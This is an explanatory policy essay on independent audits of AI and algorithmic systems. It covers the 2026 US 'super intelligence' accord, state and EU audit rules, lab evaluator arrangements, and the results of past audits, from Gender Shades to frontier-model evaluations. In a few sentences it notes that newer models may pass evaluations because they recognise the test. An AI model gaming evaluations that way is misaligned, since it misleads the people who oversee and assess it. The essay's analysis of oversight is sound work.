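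The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the finished job.

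The companies initially had no deadlines. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
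| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

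The order of the dates is awkward. The companies can hire their auditors a month before they must settle the standards for the controls the auditors will check. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have much to report, since even a limited AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks. The January meetings will probably be about plans, unless a company hired its auditor early.

### Who counts as independent?

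The accord does not define "independent". Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't establish who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, a developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks.

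Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Some of the remedies, such as minimum qualifications for assessors and independent quality reviews, would probably bring business to firms like Schellman and make it harder for new competitors to enter. But the main criticism is correct, and anyone can check it against the accord's text. Desai also accepts that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

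The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that doesn't sell audits, has similar worries. It thinks a badly designed audit system could neglect the harms that affect people most. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could satisfy it without having an auditor check whether its chatbot discriminates or encourages emotional dependence.

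It's also unclear whether an evaluator such as METR would count as the external auditor. The September text allows "an auditor or evaluator", but the December statement refers only to an auditor whom the company will "hire". METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, so a strict reading of "hire" might exclude it, even though it has some of the deepest access of any evaluator.

### State laws: disclosure and audits

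California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but no audit. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

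Under SB 53, a developer that uses no outside evaluators has to disclose this but isn't breaking the law. It also doesn't have to publish its test questions, settings or raw results. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. That version could help an investigator reconstruct what the company knew, though it may not contain enough to rerun a test.

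In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including some false statements about catastrophic risk. But verification is the less developed part of the approach, because the law doesn't give the state a general right to run its own tests on models. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluation.

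New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the model of California's SB 53. Developers have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Like SB 53, the act doesn't require an independent audit.

Illinois goes further. Its SB 315 requires similar frameworks and reports, plus an annual audit by an independent third party. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also has rules on access, on keeping the audit results and on publishing them. (The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave advice on the Illinois bill.)

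An annual audit may be frequent enough if the auditors mostly check whether a company follows its published framework, because procedures change more slowly than models. Auditors would need to measure failure rates more often, because the model behind a typical endpoint will probably change within a year.

Two other states are deciding who may work as an auditor:

- **California:** SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits.
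- **Virginia:** HB 797 tells a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

A register would help people find out who did an audit and could make auditors easier to discipline. But California's ban might discourage people from repeating audits if regulators interpret "AI audit" broadly. A university team that wants to rerun a published test shouldn't have to register as an audit business first.

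### What Washington is considering

An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't approve or block a launch under this scheme.

The White House then decided not to publish its framework for these reviews. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), only the companies that might take part would know the details. In a September letter to Trump, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the administration to release the framework and develop it openly. The good reasons for keeping some cybersecurity tests secret don't extend to the whole framework. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether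 two reviewed models faced the same standard.

Congress has several proposals before it, including two from 2026 that have not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full name includes "Independent Evaluation".

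Even a mandatory test can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The framework also left "severe risk" undefined. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still has no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

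The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Congress adopted it, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before anyone knew whether the audits worked. The framework would also be hard to reconcile with creating a federal body to check auditors' work.

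### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A system counts as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system and its documentation against the Act's requirements.

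For many uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The firm selling the hiring assistant from the earlier example would check its own quality controls and technical documents, then sign a declaration. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems. Many medical devices also need one under existing product rules. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which a national authority has approved. For biometric systems, the notified body can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

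The bank's chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk if it only answered customers' questions, but it would if the bank also used it to assess whether customers could repay a loan.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so there will be few formal assessments to compare for at least another year.

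Once the duties apply, providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. They can describe some changes in advance, and those don't require a new assessment. These rules are similar to those suggested earlier for the bank's certificate. Public authorities will also be able to demand documents, test data and, in some cases, source code. The authorities could use this material to redo part of an assessment, but a consumer group couldn't.

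The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

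Under the safety chapter, developers must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must be qualified, and the developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. A developer can skip the external test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call, and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

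Both exceptions are understandable, but a developer could apply them too broadly because it chooses the evaluators and initially judges whether two models are similar. The main check is that the developer must justify skipping an external test when it reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must also include any reports from external evaluators, if confidentiality allows. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

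The Code is unusual in explicitly requiring evaluations to be reproducible, though it doesn't let everyone try to reproduce them. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the rules with fines. The AI Office still might not repeat a test, because it needs enough specialists and must act before the developer replaces the model.

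(The EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's law on hiring tools already require audits, but of large online platforms and of hiring software rather than advanced models as such.)

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI now give some outsiders more access than any of the American laws appears to require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

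Anthropic likens the six to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't end the supervision because it dislikes a finding, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A good test would be whether METR publishes something that costs Anthropic money or delays a release, and keeps its access.

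OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI uses four assessors, so they could repeat each other's work, which Anthropic's arrangement doesn't allow. If two of them examined the same question separately, their disagreements would show how much the result depends on the assessor. But if each assessor covers a different subject, nobody will have checked any of their findings. Even a short delay could matter, because OpenAI might replace the model before the report comes out.

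METR works with both companies, so it could run the same test on each and reveal differences that would be useful to customers. But the public would then depend heavily on one organisation's methods, so somebody else should occasionally repeat METR's work.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | What access the auditor gets | What becomes public | Who may repeat the work |
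|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | Not specified | No report required | Nobody has a right to |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | None required | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Nobody has a general right to |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The law has rules on access | The law has rules on publishing audit results | The Transparency Coalition mentions no right for a second team |
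| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Often nobody, as the provider assesses itself; otherwise usually the provider | Documents and test data; the model itself in some cases | For most listed uses, an entry in an EU database | Public authorities, in part |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
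| Anthropic and METR | The two parties, by agreement | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | No general right; other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | The parties, by agreement | Whatever the agreed scope requires | The assessors' reports, after redactions and possible delays | The other assessors, if their scopes overlap |

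In almost every row, the company chooses who examines it or agrees to the choice. The arrangements differ more on publication, where the company agreements look better than the accord. None of them combines METR's access with the AI Office's power to appoint a second team, though a law could.

### The case for starting with voluntary terms

Some people think it is too early to write detailed audit rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a law had prescribed a safety test two years ago, auditors might still be repeating it after models had learned to recognise it.

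*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, cautions that valid evaluations are still hard to build and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Under a voluntary scheme, companies can start at once, try different kinds of auditor and drop methods that fail. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accept that governments may later turn the commitments into law.

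This is a good argument against prescribing test methods, but it does little to justify leaving everything else voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53, which lets companies choose their methods but legally requires them to disclose what they did. They want early policies to produce evidence for later ones. The accord will produce little evidence that outsiders can use if the auditors' reports go only to the companies' boards.

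(Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have ties to the organisations involved. One of its writers works at Transluce and another has since joined Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties don't refute the argument, and they also don't all point in the same direction, because Transluce might benefit from more demand for outside assessments.)

The six companies could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. Before each audit, a company could publish the auditor's name, who is paying, the criteria and the access it has agreed to give. Afterwards, it could publish the report with every redaction marked and keep the tested configuration available to a second auditor for a few months. These steps wouldn't commit anyone to a test that might soon be obsolete. If Congress did legislate in 2027, it would have reports from six companies to compare, and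 perhaps a few cases in which a second auditor had reached a different conclusion.

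## What have audits achieved so far?

It's too early to judge the White House accord or the audit law in Illinois, but researchers and officials have checked what some earlier audits achieved. They looked at audits of face-analysis software, audits under New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms, and more than three years of outside tests on frontier models.

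### The same faces, fifteen months later

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells Face++.

The existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one set, so a program could fail on nearly all of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

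These portraits should have been easy to classify, because the lighting was steady and people held similar poses. Even so, Buolamwini and Gebru found that the programs had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the companies' current software and on software from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is each program's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

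| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the results and the others after about six months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

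### Did the audit cause the improvement?

A lucky choice of photographs can't explain the change, because the photographs were the same both times. But several other explanations are possible.

The whole industry might have been improving anyway. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that companies weren't all improving at the same speed, which is the best evidence that the audit mattered. But nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 52 points then, it would have narrowed by more than Microsoft's or IBM's without any audit.

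The companies might also have tuned their software to this test. They didn't have the benchmark itself, but the published description was detailed enough for IBM to build a copy. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its copy, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% on the original. Much of the difference probably came from the scoring, because IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A customer who read IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

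The repeat had a similar weakness, because it left out faces for which a program gave no answer. A new version that gave no answer for more of the difficult faces would have seemed more accurate.

The audit probably contributed to the updates by IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to it when they announced them, and the timing fits. But the companies may already have planned some of this work, and the repeat audit can't show how much they would have done without the publicity.

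A later audit used different photographs, of celebrities, which helps show whether companies had tuned their systems to the earlier ones. *Saving Face* reports a gap on the same task of only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai, another face-analysis company. So the improvement seems to have carried over to new faces. Amazon's small gap also came after Raji and Buolamwini had named the company, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable because they used different photographs.

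The improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020) found large differences between groups on those tasks, even at companies that had almost closed the gap in recognising gender. Repeating only the original test would not have revealed these differences. The paper suggests that public audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the task that auditors tested.

In the TikTok reproduction, a changed result made it harder to tell whether the first audit had been right. Here the researchers were looking for change, and they could measure it by using the same set of faces each time.

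### A small calculation from New York's hiring law

Buolamwini and Gebru had no legal power over the companies. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers can't use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

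The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose the hiring assistant from earlier screens 100 men and 100 women, and recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is

(40/100) / (50/100) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

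American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in this example has a ratio of exactly 0.8, and recommending one fewer woman would put it below the threshold. With so few applicants, chance can change the ratio a lot. An approximate 95% confidence interval for it runs from 0.59 to 1.09.

Missing demographic data can matter just as much. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far a ratio could move if applicants of unknown sex or race all belonged to one group. Suppose the published ratio is 0.8, but it leaves out 20 people who applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 120 women selected) and 1 if it selected them all (60 of 120).

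Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, although it might face a discrimination case under another one.

### Who complied?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a serious job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, notices to applicants from 13, and both from only 11.

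This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers asked about the findings, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

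The researchers call this situation "null compliance". If an outsider finds no audit, the employer might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have put the report somewhere hard to find. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. That may be because employers withhold bad results. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. Publishing a poor ratio can lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing.

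### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result differs less from the earlier study's than it seems, because that study's reports averaged about 30 ratios each, and an audit needs only one ratio below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where an audit gave the number of such applicants, the researchers worked out the possible range for each ratio. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this would require all these applicants to belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

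Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if there isn't enough real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will give every group about the same result, whatever the real tool does. Any team that reran the calculation would probably get a similar favourable result without learning whether the tool discriminates.

Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. No ratio should be above 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. This was generally because auditors had made different decisions about which groups could serve as the comparison.

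Yearly audits should at least show whether a tool is getting better, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new audits used data from the same period as the old ones, and others used newer data or a mixture. The reports didn't include version numbers or otherwise make clear whether the tool had changed substantially. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their study because it disappeared before they saved a copy.

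They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on a public website. They published their own data and code, so others can at least repeat their analysis.

### One problem or seventeen?

The State Comptroller, New York State's chief financial watchdog, reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

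In this rare case, two public bodies checked the same audit documents. Neither needed access to a hiring tool, and nothing had changed between the checks. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller counted 17 potential problems, not proven violations, so the true number may be lower, but it would have to be much lower for the department's check to look reliable.

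The city also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Even an applicant who worked out that a company had broken the law would probably have failed to get a complaint through to the department.

The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. (DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on such laws, so it has an interest in warning them about stricter enforcement.)

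Local Law 144 has produced public data that wouldn't otherwise exist, and a second check of the city's work. But there's little evidence that it has made hiring fairer. The students' study concludes that researchers can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it, or just made it harder to monitor.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an independent audit every year for online services, including social networks and search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). If it isn't simply positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) adds that the platform must then document its response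 in an implementation report. The auditors are firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte.

These rules solve several of New York's problems. The law names the companies it covers, so a missing report would be obvious. The reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action. An unfavorable audit opinion leads to a formal response.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. It focused on three sets of rules: those on how platforms explain their recommendations and let users control them, the ban on using profiles to target advertising at minors, and the ban on targeting people by sensitive data such as their religion. It found significant inconsistencies in the auditors' methods and conclusions.

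Some of the inconsistency comes from the law. Platforms have to explain in "plain and intelligible language" which criteria are "most significant" in their recommendations, but the law doesn't define either phrase or say how much evidence is enough. One auditor might accept a page of technical terms as plain enough because it is accurate, while another might want to see whether teenagers understand it.

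But different conclusions don't prove that the auditors had different standards. If one firm passes YouTube and another fails TikTok on the same rule, YouTube may comply better. To separate the auditor's strictness from the platform's behaviour, two firms would have to audit the same rule on the same platform without seeing each other's work. The Commission could ask for this on one rule each year at a modest cost.

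### Checking the controls or checking the feed

The auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. It gives them five main ways to collect evidence. They can inspect documents or code, watch staff carry out a procedure, ask people questions, get confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves.

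The last of these is a kind of repetition, but it usually tests a control instead of its effect. If a platform says that advertisers can't use profiles to reach anyone under 18, an auditor could try to set up such a campaign and confirm that the platform blocks it. This shows that the block works for that campaign on that day, but not which advertisements teenagers see or what happens to a 15-year-old whom the platform has wrongly classified as an adult.

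Solarova and colleagues think this approach suits accounting systems, which stay fairly stable until somebody changes them, better than recommender systems, which keep changing in response to their users. They also warn against relying on what a platform says about itself. In earlier research, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would have passed the platform.

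They propose adding tests with simulated users. To test the rule on minors, auditors could create accounts that appear to belong to teenagers and adults, give them the same interests, and compare the advertisements they receive. This would test what the platform does, and another team could repeat it if the auditors published their methods. But the TikTok reproduction found that such results can change within a few years and that platforms may ban the bots. Auditors would therefore need the platform's cooperation and a plan to repeat the tests often.

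Sekwenz and colleagues also recommend checking samples of posts. Posts sampled before moderation show what people are trying to upload, while posts sampled afterwards show what users can see. An auditor who samples only after moderation won't find the legal posts that the platform wrongly removed. The EU's audit rules already require auditors to justify their sampling method and sample size, which would help a second team repeat the audit.

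Neither group wants a single procedure for every platform. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that rigid rules could stop auditors from adapting to different services. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the same small set of tests every year and let the auditors choose the rest.

Without such a set, a later round of audits can't easily show whether the first one worked. If the auditor's opinion on TikTok's compliance with a rule went from negative to positive, TikTok might have fixed the problem, or the auditor might have changed its method or its reading of the law. The implementation reports help because an auditor can check each promised measure, but a platform can carry out a measure in full without reducing the harm.

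Enforcement action isn't clear evidence of the audits' influence either. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out.

### What happened to 1,120 findings about frontier models

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026) examines whether AI companies act on what outside evaluators find. For the study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports covered March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings.

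They first narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be credible safety hazards under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and credit the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no such response.

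Governments did little more. The team found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Why no public response doesn't mean no response

The 86% figure measures missing public evidence, and a company can act without leaving any. It might fix a weakness in the next model without saying why, or keep a new safeguard secret so that attackers can't study it. It might also have already known about the problem and seen no reason to credit the evaluator.

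The share of findings with a documented response is the product of two unknown numbers:

share with a documented response = share acted on × share of those actions documented and credited

The study found 25 responses to 179 findings, or 14%. Companies would produce that figure if they acted on 14% of findings and always documented and credited what they did, but also if they acted on 70% and documented and credited only one action in five. The first case would be alarming, while the second would be mainly a problem of openness, although outsiders would still have no way to check that the fixes worked.

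The face-analysis case shows that a company's public statements can miss real improvements. Megvii appeared to be the least responsive of the three companies, at least in English-language sources. If the Belfer team had judged it by its public statements, they would probably have counted it as another company that did nothing. But when Raji and Buolamwini reran the test, the gap for Megvii's Face++ had fallen from 33.7 points to 3.6.

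Some responses may also arrive later. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months to release new versions, but the newest findings in the Belfer study were only about three months old when it came out. A second team might classify some findings differently, because deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement.

On the other hand, a developer that had solved a serious problem would normally want customers and regulators to know, so it would be surprising if most of the 154 findings had led to substantial but secret improvements. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that others can verify. That narrower conclusion is well supported and still worrying.

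The best way to learn more would be to repeat the original tests for a sample of the 154 findings on the companies' current models. If a problem has gone, somebody fixed it, whether or not the company announced it. But this only works if the evaluators kept their test materials, and a newer model might pass because it recognises the test.

### Is it audit-washing?

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company take credit for work it hasn't done. The term follows "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their environmental efforts. One of the paper's examples is a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, though courts ruled against the company in several cases during the same period. Such assessments check a company against its own goals, a weakness the White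 House accord shares.

An audit that changes nothing is audit-washing only if somebody uses it to mislead people. Meta's civil rights audit, which the German Marshall Fund discusses at length, illustrates the difference. Meta, then called Facebook, commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was highly critical. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of its proposals but not all of them. The problem was that Facebook could decide for itself how to respond to the criticism, because nobody had the power to make it adopt the rest.

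New York's hiring audits fit the charge best of the four cases. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data, and its dashboard showed every result in green. One auditor passed tools even when race or sex was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure. These examples don't show that most employers wanted to deceive people, but the green dashboard would reassure an applicant who saw it more than the evidence justified.

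The charge hardly applies to Gender Shades, because the companies didn't commission it and it made them look bad. IBM's much lower figure from its own test comes closer to fitting the charge, though IBM did state its confidence threshold.

The European audits are harder to judge. Auditors can give a negative opinion, and they have to publish their methods. But the platforms pay them, and a positive opinion based mainly on documents could give users more confidence than it should. The opinion would be less misleading if the auditors stated whether they had tested the platform's behaviour or only its procedures.

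The Belfer figures show that few companies publicly credit a fix to an outside finding, but not how companies use the evaluations in their advertising, so they can't settle whether the criticism applies to frontier model developers. It would be fair to criticise a developer that lists its outside evaluators at a launch without saying what they found, but not one that publishes an unfavourable report and explains why it disagrees.

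### What made follow-up possible

| Case | Fixed test | Public result | Legal duty | Named recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes, the same portraits | Yes, with the companies' names | None | The three companies |
| Local Law 144 | A fixed formula, but changing data | Scattered across employers' websites, if posted at all | To audit and publish, but not to fix anything | None; employers don't have to send in their audits |
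| DSA audits | No; auditors choose most of their methods | Yes | To audit and respond to recommendations | The European Commission |
| Frontier evaluations | Varies | Yes, for the reports in the Belfer study | Rarely any duty to respond | Usually the developer |

Although no law backed the face-analysis audit, it has the clearest record of improvement because researchers could repeat the same test on the software without asking the companies what they had done. The weakness of a fixed test, as *Saving Face* found, is that companies may fix only what it measures.

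Publishing audit results seems to help when readers can compare companies. Buolamwini and Gebru named three competitors at once, so each had a reason not to be the last to improve. Job seekers in New York would have to search dozens of websites to compare companies, and most wouldn't find the reports.

A legal duty reliably produces audits only if it is clear who has to comply. The DSA makes this clear by listing the platforms. Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, which may explain much of the difference in compliance. The duty also has to cover what happens after the audit, or a company can publish a bad result and change nothing.

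Whoever receives an audit needs the skill and will to act on it. The agency enforcing the hiring law found one problem where another office found at least 17. The European Commission has stronger powers, but it still has to make different auditors' opinions comparable.

The four cases differ in too many other ways to show which of these features matters most. Gender Shades may have worked mainly because the problem was simple to measure and fairly easy to fix. A dangerous ability in a frontier model may be hard both to measure and to fix.

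Auditors also have few tools for this stage of the work. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 people who do them. They classified 126 of the tools as useful for analysing a system's performance, but only two for communicating the results and 14 for pressing for change. Their list stops in 2023, so the numbers will have changed, and it consists mostly of English-language tools. Still, the imbalance fits the Belfer results, since evaluators have become good at producing findings but lack a reliable way to get a response to them.

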